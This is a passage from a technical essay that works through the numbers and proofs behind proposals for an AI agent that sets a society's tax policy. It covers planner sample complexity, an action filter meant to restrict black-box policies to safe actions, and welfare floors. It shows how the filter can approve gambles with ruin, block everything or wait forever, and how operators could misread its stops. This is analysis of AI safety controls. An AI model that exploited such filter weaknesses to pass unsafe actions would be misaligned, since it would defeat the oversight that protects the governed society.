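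Theorem 3 gives formulas for H, K, C and n. Suppose that γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, utilities lie between 0 and 1, welfare is the ordinary mean, there are two possible tax rates, and the world model is perfect, so that d = 0. The range of discounted welfare is then 2, so a tolerance of 10% makes ε = 0.2. The theorem has one more free parameter, k, which is the number of decisions after which the proof counts all later welfare as lost. Here k = 10.

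The allowance for each controllable error comes out at

β = (1 − γ)²ε/8 − (1 − γ)γ^k/8 ≈ 0.00619.

The depth must be at least the logarithm of β to the base γ, which is 7.3, so H = 8. The number of samples for each action in each imagined state must be at least

K = (1/β²) × [ln(24k/δ) + (H − 1) × ln((H − 1) × 2/β²)] ≈ 26,107 × 98.1 ≈ 2.56 million.

C must be at least γ²/(1 − γ)² times K, which equals K when γ = 0.5. Each imagined state then has two actions with 2.56 million successors each, or about 5.1 million branches, and the tree is eight levels deep. The planner must call the world model about 5 × 10⁵³ times to set one year's tax rate, which would take about 10²⁸ years at a billion billion calls a second.

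Every assessor would also have to judge about as many imagined societies, which no human can do. In practice, a learned reward model would have to estimate their judgments, and its errors would add to the six terms, which assume that people report their true utilities.

Moderate changes to the inputs greatly increase the number of calls. If the world model has a divergence of 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats, about a quarter of what Theorem 2 permits, that divergence uses up half of ε. The remaining errors must then be about half as large, so the planner needs nine levels and 13 million samples, and the number of calls rises to nearly 10⁶⁷. At γ = 0.9, planning requires a depth of 64 and more than 10⁷⁰⁰ calls even with a perfect model.

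Berdoz and Wattenhofer's additions do not cause this. With the same numbers, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 8 and about 5.4 million samples, even though their planner is given the exact rewards. Their guarantee has no δ, so it should be compared with Corollary 4, the δ = 0 version of Theorem 3, which needs about 4.0 million samples.

The number of calls is this large partly because the proof rounds generously. Solving the underlying inequality numerically, instead of using the theorem's formula, gives K ≈ 1.47 million and about 6 × 10⁵¹ calls. Kearns and colleagues describe larger reductions. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree matter less, so the agent can sample less there. If the number of samples at depth i shrinks in proportion to γ^(2i), the running time falls to roughly its square root, here to somewhere near 10²⁷. The agent can also merge identical imagined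 states at the same depth. In an economy with four possible states, each level then has at most four nodes, and a few hundred million calls are enough. A real society rarely returns to exactly the same state, so somebody would first have to decide which differences between states to ignore, and that decision adds to the world model's error.

Some of the growth is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues prove that any planner that can only query a simulator must, in the worst case, make a number of calls exponential in the depth. Their example is a branching tree of states with a single reward hidden at the end of one path. The planner has no information about which path it is, so it has to try a large share of them. However, for γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, this lower bound is only about five calls, far below the 10⁵³ calls of sparse sampling, so it does not show that a guarantee of this kind requires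 that many. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether a planner exists whose number of calls grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

### Asking a sample of the population

The number of assessors depends on the population N and the welfare function. For the ordinary mean, Theorem 3 requires

n = N / (1 + N/(2K)),

which approaches 2K as the population grows. In the worked example that limit is about 5.1 million people. A country of 80 million would have to ask 4.8 million of them, and a country of one million would have to ask 84% of its inhabitants.

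These numbers are far larger than those of an opinion poll, mainly because so many estimates have to be right at once. About 48,000 assessors could estimate mean welfare in one state to within 0.0062 with 95% confidence. But the planner relies on about 10⁴⁷ imagined states, and because an error could occur in any of them, the proof makes the chance of a single error about 10⁻⁸⁵. The formula also gives about twice the number needed, because it replaces a factor that is close to 1 for large samples with its maximum, 2.

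For other values of q, the answer depends heavily on the lowest possible utility. The next table assumes utilities between 0.1 and 1 in a population of 80 million. ε is again 10% of the range, and everything else is as before.

| q | Kind of average | Assessors required | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary mean | 4.8 million | 6% |
| 0.99 | Almost the ordinary mean | 69 million | 86% |
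| 0 | Geometric mean | 24 million | 30% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 77 million | 96% |

The general trend is real, because a power mean with a low q depends strongly on the few people who are badly off, and a sample may contain too many or too few of them. The jump between q = 1 and q = 0.99 is an artefact, since the two averages are almost identical and should need nearly the same sample size. For q strictly between 0 and 1, Berdoz and Wattenhofer bound a single quantity with the highest possible utility in one place and the lowest possible in another. As q approaches 1, this inflates the limiting number of assessors by a factor of (U_max/U_min)², here 100. They acknowledge that their results are poor for q ≠ 1 and attribute this to a known property of the power mean, but near q = 1 much of the problem comes from the bound.

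At q = −∞, sampling fails because a random sample of n people from a population of N misses the worst-off person with probability 1 − n/N. With 4.8 million assessors out of 80 million, that probability is 94%. If one person is at 0.2 and everyone else is at 0.9, a sample without that person puts welfare at 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the error can't be detected from the answers. Reducing the risk to 5% requires asking 76 million people. That 5% applies to only one state, and different people may be worst off in different states. The same problem arises at q = +∞ with the best-off person.

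### Gaps in the proof

Three steps of the published proof do not hold as written, though all three can be repaired.

The induction over the depth of the tree starts from the claim that Q* is at most ΔU/(1 − γ). This is true only if U_min is zero, but the power means for q ≠ 1 require U_min to be positive. The first step of the induction holds if the estimates at the bottom of the tree start from U_min/(1 − γ) instead of zero. This change raises the estimates for all actions at the top by the same amount, so the planner still chooses the same action.

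The proof has a subtler gap in how it treats the assessors. The sampling lemma (Lemma 5) shows that the assessors' welfare is probably close to the population's in any one given state. The proof then applies this to an average over all possible next states, although the same assessors judge all of them and may well misrepresent the population in a few. Allowing for a small share of misjudged states can fix this. In the worked example, the chance that the assessors misjudge more than one in a million of the next states, weighted by probability, is at most 10⁻⁷⁹. Otherwise, the misjudged states add at most 0.000001 to an allowance of 0.0062.

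The proof of Theorem 3 contains a similar mistake where it moves from single decisions to a whole future. It follows one course of events in which the first k decisions all rest on good estimates, but a policy's value is an average over every course of events. Corollary 4 avoids the problem, as Kearns and colleagues did before, by counting the greatest possible loss whenever an estimate fails. With the sample sizes of the worked example, this method limits the loss to about 0.198, just inside the tolerance of 0.2. The method requires the agent to draw new samples and new assessors for each decision, because if the same people served every year, one unlucky draw would affect every year.

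The proof also has K in one place where it should have C. C is larger than K when γ is above 0.5, so the printed inequality is then too weak. This doesn't affect the result, because the theorem's formula for K also satisfies the correct inequality.

### How much accuracy is really needed

The accuracy condition is stricter than necessary, partly because of Lemma 6, which limits how far two averages can differ when the divergence is d. The lemma measures the averaged quantity from its lowest value. Measuring from the middle of its range halves the limit, so the lemma's factor of 2 is unnecessary. The permitted divergence depends on the square of this limit, so removing the factor makes the permitted divergence four times as large. In the earlier example of the 10% risk, the bound on next year's error falls from 0.61 to 0.31.

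Organising the argument differently tightens the error bound more. Berdoz and Wattenhofer count the model's error twice, once as it builds up through the tree and again as the agent repeats its choices year after year. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, instead bounds how much the value of one fixed policy can differ between the model and reality. In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the lemma's bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), whereas the bound in the proof of Theorem 3 grows with the cube.

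The lemma covers the choice of a policy too. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) compares the truly best policy with the one that is best in the simulator. The simulator may underrate the first and overrate the second, each by at most the error in the lemma, and by definition it ranks the second at least as high. The agent therefore loses at most twice that error. For a social Markov decision process, this gives a loss of at most √(2d) × ΔW/(1 − γ), plus whatever the planner loses by solving the model imperfectly, which more computing can make as small as desired. The condition then becomes

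d < ε²(1 − γ)² / (2ΔW²).

This condition is weaker than the one in Theorem 2 by a factor of 4/(1 − γ)². The table shows the permitted divergence in nats when ε is 10% of the range.

| γ | Theorem 2 | With Lemma 6 tightened | With the simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.9 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

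At γ = 0.9, the tolerable error in the model's estimate of a 10% risk is now about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.015, which is an improvement but still very small.

Tightening the simulation lemma's error bound further would gain little. Imagine a society with welfare 1 that has a 1% chance each year of falling to 0 forever, and a model that overlooks the risk. At γ = 0.9, the model predicts a discounted welfare of 10, while the true value is 9.08. The lemma allows for an error of 1, close to the actual 0.92. At γ = 0.99, it allows for an error of 100, while the actual error is about 50, because the bound doesn't reflect that a society can collapse only once. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), derive a bound that accounts for this effect and is exact, including its constants. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware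 Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that further progress has to come from training models differently rather than from a finer analysis of the same gap.

Another possibility is to drop the requirement that the model be accurate everywhere. Theorem 2's condition uses the worst error over all states and actions, so one badly modelled state can violate it even if society would never enter that state. A second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the model's error on data from past policy, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the old one. This is much closer to something a government could check, but the bound gets looser as the agent's tax rates move away from those already tried.

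### Whether any model of society is accurate enough

Suppose the agent estimates the risk of stagnation by counting how often stagnation followed a given tax rate in a given state. Its expected divergence after m observations is about 1/(2m) nats. Reaching the limit of Theorem 2 takes about 6,400 observations at γ = 0.5 and 4 million at γ = 0.9, or 400 and 10,000 under the weaker condition. A country that sets one rate a year would need centuries even in the easiest of these cases, and it would have to be in the same state each time. A usable model must therefore use economic theory to combine data across countries, periods and tax rates, and the divergence then depends on whether the theory is right.

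The usual measures of how accurate current economic forecasts are cannot be compared with these limits. Suppose that forecasters receive a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Their average penalty is the sum of the unpredictability of the economy and the KL divergence of their forecasts from the truth. Nobody knows the first part, so we cannot calculate the second from past forecasts. Average errors in predicted growth or inflation mix the two in the same way. Records of past forecasts also cover only the policies that governments chose.

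Forecast records can still rule models out. If one model's average penalty exceeds another's by 0.01 nats over a long enough run, the unpredictable part of the penalty cancels because both models share it. The worse model's average divergence must then be at least 0.01 nats, and so must its largest divergence, which is more than any limit in the table. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a model is within the limits, since both models may share the same mistake.

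It is perhaps more realistic to start from the model's accuracy and work out what the agent can guarantee. Suppose the model's worst error, measured by divergence, is to mistake a 10% risk for 5%. At γ = 0.5, the formula behind Theorem 2 then gives a tolerance of 163% of the welfare range, which guarantees nothing, since even the worst policy is within 100%. The simulation lemma lowers the tolerance to 41%, but at γ = 0.9 it also gives more than 100%. Berdoz and Wattenhofer reach a similar conclusion without such numbers. They expect the state of knowledge to determine the model's accuracy, and so the achievable ε, and they doubt that a society would make its main decisions by maximising "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They therefore use the planner only to check the actions that some other policy proposes.

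## When a safe policy exists, and how any policy can be restricted to safe actions

To check another policy's proposals, the agent needs a standard that is easier to meet than near-optimality. Berdoz and Wattenhofer choose a welfare floor ω between the lowest and highest possible discounted welfare, and an error probability δ. They call a policy *δ-ω-safe* if, in any current state s, the inequality

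expected V*(s′) ≥ ω, with s′ drawn from p(·|s, a),

holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any action a that the policy might take. As with near-optimal policies, δ covers only the agent's own sampling errors. A state is *destructive* if its V* is below ω, so that no policy can reach the floor from there.

### Which states need a safe action

Suppose for now that the agent knows V* and the transition probabilities exactly. It can then tell with certainty whether each action satisfies the inequality, so δ doesn't matter. A safe policy exists if and only if every state in which the policy must act has at least one action whose expected next-state V* is at least ω.

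We can translate this into a condition on V* of the current state. The best action in s gives V*(s) = r + γ × (expected V* of the next state), and the reward r lies between U_min and U_max. Therefore:

- If V*(s) ≥ U_max + γω, the best action is safe. Even after subtracting the largest possible reward, at least γω remains for the future.
- If V*(s) < U_min + γω, no action is safe, because a safe action would give at least U_min now and γω later.

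With utilities between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ω = 5, the two thresholds are 5.5 and 4.5. Between them, whether a state has a safe action depends on when the welfare arrives. Suppose a state's only action gives a year at welfare 1 and then leads to a state with a V* of 4.67. Its own V* is 5.2, so it isn't destructive, but it has no safe action. Now suppose a state's only action is a year of reconstruction at welfare 0, which leads to a state with a V* of 5.2. Its own V* is 4.68, so it is destructive, but it isn't a trap, because reconstruction is a safe action.

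The phrase "any current state" causes a larger problem. In the depleted state of the toy economy, V* is permanently 20, so no action can meet a floor of 40, or any other floor above 20. Under the literal definition, the toy economy therefore has no safe policy for these floors, even though an agent that sets the middle rate every year never comes near depletion. A single inescapable state of ruin rules out a safe policy in any society, even if no one would ever enter that state. At the other extreme, if V* is at least ω in every state, every action is safe. The literal definition is therefore useful only in societies that have destructive states but can escape all of them, which excludes permanent ruin.

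The obvious repair is to count only the states that society can reach under the policy. An elimination procedure can find a suitable set of states. It removes every state without a safe action, then every action that could lead to a removed state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the toy economy, this removes the depleted state, the booming state and the low tax rate, leaving the steady and stagnant states with the middle and high rates. However, the repair works only if some course of action is certain to avoid ruin. If a war or an epidemic could ruin society under every tax rate, even with a tiny probability, the procedure removes every state.

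A third option is to let the policy stop. The inequality applies only to actions that the policy might take, so a policy that gives every action probability zero satisfies it trivially. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use this option in their construction, although it doesn't fit their definition of a policy, which assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. If stopping is allowed, a safe policy always exists, so the important question is whether it ever acts.

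### The action filter

Theorem 8 describes how to make any policy safe, including one built on a language model whose inner workings nobody understands. The procedure only uses the probabilities that the original policy gives to each action. In the current state, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates the value Q̂ of each action with the planner that it would use to look for a near-optimal policy.
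2. It calculates a margin α, chosen so that each estimate is within α of the true Q* with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. It keeps the actions for which Q̂ ≥ γω + U_max + α.
4. It rescales the original policy's probabilities for these actions so that they add up to 1, and picks one accordingly.
5. If the original policy gives no probability to any of these actions, the agent stops.

If Q̂ is at least γω + U_max + α and differs from Q* by at most α, then Q* is at least γω + U_max. Q* is this year's reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. The reward is at most U_max, so the second term is at least γω, which is the safety condition.

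In the toy economy with ω = 40 and perfect estimates, the threshold is 0.9 × 40 + 9 = 45. The filter blocks the low rate, which scores 27, and keeps the middle and high rates, which score 60 and 57. If the original policy chose the low, middle and high rates with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, then after rescaling, the probabilities are 62.5% for the middle rate and 37.5% for the high rate.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula for this step gives probabilities of 250% and 150% because it divides by 1 − Π(s) instead of Π(s), where Π(s) is the total probability of the remaining actions, here 80%. Both the conference version and the preprint contain this error. Theorem 8 still holds, because safety depends only on which actions keep a positive probability.

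Using U_max in the threshold makes the filter stricter than the definition. With a floor of 55, the threshold in the toy economy is 58.5, so the filter blocks the high rate even though the stagnant state has a V* of 60. With a floor of 58, the threshold is 61.2 and the filter blocks everything, even though both the middle and the high rate lead to states with a V* of 60. The filter would also block the year of reconstruction described above, which scores 4.68 against a threshold of 5.5, so a society in trouble could not use it to recover.

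The agent could avoid this by leaving this year's reward out of the test and comparing the average estimated V* over the sampled next states directly with ω, adding a margin of α/γ. The planner already computes this average as part of Q̂, so the change requires no extra computation. The existing error bounds also cover this version.

The proof shows that each estimate is accurate with probability 1 − δ, but not that all of them are accurate together with that probability. Suppose a policy spreads its probability over 20 tax rates, all unsafe, and the filter wrongly approves each one with an independent probability of 5%. The chance that it approves at least one is 64%. In that case, the agent would certainly take an unsafe action, because rescaling gives all the probability to the approved rates. Dividing δ by the number of possible actions fixes this and changes α only slightly, because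 α depends only on the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ.

Counting welfare beyond the horizon as zero left a gap in the planner's proof, but it does not make the filter unsafe. It can only lower the scores, and the filter is unsafe only when a score is too high.

### When the filter blocks everything

The margin in Theorem 8 is

α = 2ΔU × d′/(1 − γ)² + (sampling errors) + γ^H × ΔU/(1 − γ),

where d is again the world model's largest KL divergence from the truth, and d′ is √(d/2) for small d. As with the planner, more computing and more assessors shrink everything except the first term.

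No score can exceed W_max, the highest possible discounted welfare, which equals U_max/(1 − γ). The filter therefore blocks every action when γω + U_max + α is greater than W_max. Since W_max − U_max = γW_max, this happens whenever

α > γ(W_max − ω).

For utilities between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ω = 5, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5. The model's error adds 200 × √(d/2) to α, which exceeds 4.5 once d is above about 0.001 nats. A model that estimates a true 10% risk as 8.7% has roughly this divergence. Above this divergence, the filter blocks everything, no matter how many samples it draws or how well society is doing.

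The table compares this limit with the accuracy that Theorem 2 requires for a near-optimal policy. The floor is halfway between the lowest and highest possible discounted welfare, and the tolerance for near-optimality is 10% of the range.

| γ | Divergence above which the filter blocks everything | Divergence permitted for near-optimality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
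| 0.99 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer are right that safety is a much weaker requirement than near-optimality. The filter tolerates a model error about 100 times as large at γ = 0.5 and about 8,000 times as large at γ = 0.9. An agent that learns a single risk by counting would need about 500 observations to reduce its error to 0.001 nats, compared with 4 million for near-optimality. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 in Lemma 6 makes the limits in the middle column four times as large.

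These limits are still optimistic, since they assume a society in which every future year could bring the highest possible welfare. In the toy economy with a floor of 40, the best action scores 60 and the threshold is 45 + α, so the filter blocks every action once α exceeds 15, which takes a divergence of only 0.00023 nats. With utilities between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the earlier model that mistakes a 10% risk for a 5% risk makes α about 20, twice the range of discounted welfare. The filter would then block every action even with a floor of zero, which all actions meet by definition. At γ = 0.5, the filter could approve actions under the same model only for floors below about 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 2.

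The filter also needs a lot of computing. With a perfect model, two tax rates, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and a floor halfway up the range, it needs about 10¹⁷ calls to the world model and 20,000 assessors before it can approve anything. That is far less than the near-optimal planner's 5 × 10⁵³ calls and 5 million assessors, and large computers could at least handle the calls. But at γ = 0.9, the filter needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ calls. If a learned reward model replaces the assessors, the filter needs a further margin on top of α to allow for the model's error.

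Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that an inaccurate model will shrink the set of approved actions until the policy stops acting. They don't specify what happens to the society then. The country would still have a tax rate, presumably last year's or one chosen by officials, and nobody has checked its consequences. If the low rate is in force, doing nothing leads to depletion. Stopping is therefore a useful safeguard only if the fallback is itself safe.

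The filter sometimes stops unnecessarily. If the original policy proposes only the low rate, the filter stops even though it has verified the other two rates. The agent could instead take the verified action with the highest score, and Theorem 8's guarantee would still apply.

### A safe policy can wait forever

Suppose a society has welfare 0 and an available reform would permanently raise it to 1. With γ = 0.9, V* is 10, since the agent could carry out the reform at once. If the agent waits, society is in the same state next year and V* is still 10. Waiting therefore satisfies the safety condition for every possible floor.

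A policy that waits every year is safe forever and delivers nothing. The action filter doesn't prevent this, because waiting scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the threshold for ω = 5 is 5.5 + α. The high tax rate in the toy economy had a milder form of the same defect, because it delivered 30 while keeping 60 attainable.

Safety defined through V* preserves the chance of good government but does not ensure it, because V* assumes that the best possible policy takes over next year. It is reasonable to ask only this of safety if somebody else can replace or overrule the agent. But a society that has permanently handed its decisions to the agent has no such successor. Guaranteeing the welfare people actually receive requires a separate constraint that sets a floor on delivered welfare.

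### A gamble with ruin can pass the test

The safety condition applies to the *expected* V* of the next state. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a V* of 10 or one with a V* of 0. The expected V* is 5, so the action satisfies a floor of 5 despite a 50% chance of permanently ruining society.

The filter is slightly stricter than the definition, again because of U_max, but still not strict enough. Suppose the chance of success is 60%, and next year's welfare is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The action scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6. With accurate estimates, it passes the threshold of 5.5 + α if α is at most 0.5.

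A higher floor limits such gambles but doesn't exclude them. With W_max = 10, a floor of 9 still permits a 10% chance of total ruin in a single decision. A policy that took such a gamble every year, returning to a V* of 10 after each success, would have a 65% chance of ruining society within ten years. Milder failures can be much more likely. An action with a 99% chance of leading to a V* of 4.99 and a 1% chance of leading to a V* of 10 has an expected value of 5.04, so it meets a floor of 5 even though it almost certainly leads to a destructive state.

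This undermines Berdoz and Wattenhofer's remark that if the filter leaves no action, society is, with high probability, not currently in a destructive state. After the coin flip, society is in a destructive state half of the time, and a stop makes that more likely. In a destructive state, no action has a Q* above V*, which is below ω. The threshold is always at least ω, since ω cannot exceed W_max. So unless an estimate is off by more than the margin, the filter blocks every action in every destructive state.

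A stop is therefore evidence that the state is destructive. It can still have a harmless cause, such as an inaccurate world model or a policy that proposes only bad actions, and in those cases the remark may be true. But operators who took a stop as reassurance would relax when society might have lost its acceptable futures.

A better condition would limit the *probability* of entering a destructive state, say to 1%. The planner already samples next states, so it could count how many have an estimated V* below the floor plus a margin. This would require an accurate estimate for each sampled state, whereas the present test only needs an accurate average. The world model's error would be less of an obstacle, because if a model within 0.001 nats of the truth estimates the risk of an event at 1%, the true risk is at most about 1.5%.

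### Small error chances add up

The δ in the definition applies to each decision separately. Suppose δ is 1%, the policy always proposes an unsafe action, and the filter wrongly approves each one with the full 1% probability, independently of the others. Over 100 decisions, the chance of taking at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Making 100 decisions takes a century for a tax rate set once a year, but a little over three months for an agent that decides daily.

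Independence is a fair assumption if the agent draws new samples and assessors for each decision. If it keeps the same assessors, the chance that something ever goes wrong is lower, but a failure may make many decisions wrong at once.

This problem is easy to solve, unlike the gambles with ruin. Setting δ to 0.01% per decision keeps the total chance of an error to at most 1% over 100 decisions, whether or not the errors are independent. In the example with γ = 0.5 and 10¹⁷ calls, this increases the sampling part of α by only about 6%. The agent can also cover an unlimited number of decisions by shrinking δ over time. If δ is 0.6%/t² for the t-th decision, the error chances add up to less than 1% over all decisions.

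A smaller δ does not correct a mistake in d, though. If officials certify a divergence of 0.001 nats and the true value is 0.01, the margin is too small for every decision, and the resulting errors may all point the same way. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that restricting black-box policies would allow society to use their strengths "while fully removing their brittleness". But the filter can only reduce brittleness, because it permits gambles and depends on an unverified d.

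### Do safe policies have measure zero?

All of this assumes that safe policies exist and that checking actions is feasible. Yao (2025) denies both in the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, which presents five "pillars of impossibility", including the claims that safe policies have measure zero and that verifying safety is coNP-complete. Yao calls a policy perfectly safe if it never produces a harmful output for any input. This is simpler than a welfare floor because it involves neither the future nor chance, but the claims, if true, would be discouraging for any notion of safety.

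The first claim concerns policies computed by ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. Each setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A set of these points has *measure zero* if it has no volume, so a randomly chosen point lies in it with probability zero.

A set of measure zero can contain infinitely many points, as a line does in a plane. The claim could therefore be true even if many safe policies exist. It also wouldn't imply that training can't find them, because training doesn't pick parameters at random. Gradient descent in a bowl-shaped landscape approaches the lowest point, even though a single point has measure zero. Yao has a separate theorem that training paths never meet the safe set, but it assumes as axioms that this set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets.

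The proof of the measure-zero claim also fails. Yao defines a safety margin, calls a policy robustly safe if its margin is at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. So if a policy's margin is greater than ε, every policy with close enough parameters is also robustly safe, and these policies fill a small ball of positive volume. Yao argues that changing the parameters enough can still push the margin below ε, but this may take a large change, and the proof requires an arbitrarily small one. Even an unsafe policy in every small ball would not prove the claim, since a set can have gaps everywhere and still fill almost the whole space.

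A tiny network that computes b + v × max(0, wx + c) for an input x is a counterexample, if any positive output counts as safe. When b and v are both positive, the output is at least b for every input, whatever w and c are. This is one of the four sign combinations for b and v, so the safe settings fill a quarter of the parameter space.

Yao extends the claim to policies allowed a small rate of harmful outputs. The proof treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one, but the reverse is true. The preprint's simulation also contradicts the extended claim. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the threshold of 0.01. Safe policies were rare in this experiment, but if they had measure zero, the sample would almost surely have contained none.

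The verification claim is sounder. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly confirm every "no" answer when given the right evidence, which here is a single input with a harmful output. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves all cases of them quickly. To prove the claim, Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs, so a fast safety checker could also quickly determine whether a formula is always true, a problem known to be coNP-complete.

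This establishes that no fast method is known for verifying *every* policy. It doesn't show that any particular policy is hard to verify. For example, a policy that always takes the same safe action is trivial to check. The proof also covers only error tolerances below 2^−m. Yao argues that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but 2^−m shrinks as m grows. From m = 30 on, 2^−m is less than one in a billion, so the proof no longer applies to that tolerance. About three billion random tests without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the policy meets the tolerance, provided that the tests resemble the inputs the system will meet in use. That is hard to ensure when an agent's decisions change the society it governs.

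Other results support the general point that verification is hard in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Yao's result and a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It also cites a 2026 proof that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs.

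These results concern a whole policy over all its inputs. The action filter doesn't have to assess the whole policy, because it checks only the actions available in society's present state and repeats the check at the next decision. How much work the check takes depends on the number of possible actions, how far ahead the agent has to look, and how accurate its estimates must be for any action to pass, but not on the original policy's complexity.

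## Floors for individuals and groups

A society can meet a floor on average welfare while some of its members live in misery. If 99 people have a utility of 0.6 and one has 0.05, the mean is 0.595 and the geometric mean is 0.585, both above the floor of 0.55 from the earlier example. In a large population, one person's misery barely changes the average for any finite q.

The direct remedy is to promise a minimum c_i to each person or group i:

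V_i^π(μ) ≥ c_i for every i.

Here V_i^π(μ) is i's own expected discounted utility under policy π, and μ gives the probability of each starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the general problem, a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping several others above their floors.

These floors concern what people receive, so an agent that postpones a good reform forever can violate them while meeting Berdoz and Wattenhofer's safety condition. That condition is still useful because it applies at every decision, whereas the floors apply only once, to what people receive from the start onward.

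### Existence as a linear problem

Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent knows the transition probabilities. The *discounted visit frequency* f(s, a) is the share of discounted time that society spends in state s while the agent takes action a. It equals 1 − γ times the expected sum of γ^t over all years t in which this happens, so the frequencies add up to 1. A policy that meets every floor exists exactly when the following constraints have a solution:

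f(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a,

Σ_a f(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′) for every s,

Σ_{s,a} f(s, a) r_i(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)c_i for every i,

where r_i(s, a) is i's expected utility in the next state. The second line is bookkeeping: society can be in a state only by starting there or by arriving from another state. The third line contains the floors. Everything is linear in f, so standard methods can find a solution or show that none exists. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, give the formula that turns a solution back into a policy: in state s, take action a with probability f(s, a)/Σ_a f(s, a), and choose freely in states that society never visits.

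The resulting policy depends only on the current state. This restriction loses nothing, because every policy that depends on the past can be matched by one that doesn't and has the same visit frequencies. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof to Borkar. Eitan Altman developed the theory for countably many states and actions in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*. In that setting, the linear problem has infinitely many variables and has to be approximated by finite problems.

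If the floors conflict, one can prove it by finding non-negative weights for the people such that every policy's weighted sum of utilities is less than the weighted sum of the floors.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent knows the probabilities, but lets it draw samples from the true process. A government has only its world model, so it must add a margin to each floor. With a divergence of 0.001 nats, γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma limits the error in anyone's discounted utility to about 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. To guarantee a floor of 3, the government would have to plan for 5.2.

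### Lotteries and turns

Consider a society with one state, two people and two actions. Action A gives them utilities (1, 0) and action B gives (0, 1). The constraints reduce to f(A) + f(B) = 1, and a floor of c a year for both people requires f(A) ≥ c and f(B) ≥ c. A policy can meet both floors only if c ≤ 0.5. Weighting the two people equally shows that c = 0.6 is impossible, because every policy gives them 0.5 on average.

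An agent that always takes the same action leaves one person with nothing, so it has to mix A and B. It could toss a coin every year, which gives each person 0.5 in expectation, or toss a coin once and take the selected action forever. The second policy has the same visit frequencies and meets the same floors, but one person gets nothing for life. Floors on expected utility permit this lottery for the same reason that Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition permits gambles with ruin.

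Taking turns avoids leaving the outcome to luck. At γ = 0.9, strict alternation gives 0.526 to whoever goes first and 0.474 to the other, because earlier turns are discounted less. Repeating the order A, B, B, A changes this to 0.503 and 0.497, and some fixed order gives both people exactly 0.5 whenever γ is at least 0.5. For a smaller γ, the first year counts for more than all later years together, so only a lottery can give both people 0.5.

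More generally, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that the number of constraints limits how much some optimal policies randomise over any course of events, but a policy that depends only on the present state may have to randomise forever.

### Floors that can always be met

Floors chosen for their moral appeal may be impossible to meet. One way to avoid this is to choose a reference policy π₀, such as current practice, and set each person's floor to the value they get under it, c_i = V_i^π₀(μ). The reference policy meets these floors by definition, so a solution always exists. The floors also don't require comparing utilities between people, because each person's value is compared only with their own value under π₀. The agent has to calculate the floors and the values compared with them using the same world model, since floors measured in the real society may look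 impossible to meet in an inaccurate model.

A drawback of baseline floors is that anyone can veto a change that would leave them worse off. If current practice is to take action A every year, the floors are (1, 0) and only A meets them. An action C that gives (0.8, 0.8) would raise total utility from 1 to 1.6, but the floors forbid it because the first person would lose 0.2. The second person's floor guarantees only the 0 they already have. Baseline floors can also be too low for everyone. If current practice is the low tax rate that leads to depletion, floors based on it allow depletion.

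Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a softer version based on *public spirit*, a number g between 0 and 1. It allows a change if, for every person,

(1 − g) × (the person's own loss) ≤ g × (the gain in average welfare).

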